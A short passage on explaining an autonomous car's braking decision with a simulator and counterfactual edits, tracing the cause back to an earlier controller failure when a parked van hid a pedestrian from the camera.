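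A simulator solves that problem because it can redraw the road after every command. It also shows how far back an explanation may have to go. Suppose a car brakes hard because a pedestrian is three metres away. If an engineer erases the pedestrian, the car no longer brakes, so she can correctly say that he caused the braking. But he may be that close only because the controller failed to slow down two seconds earlier, when a parked van hid him from the camera. The engineer needs an explanation of that earlier decision.
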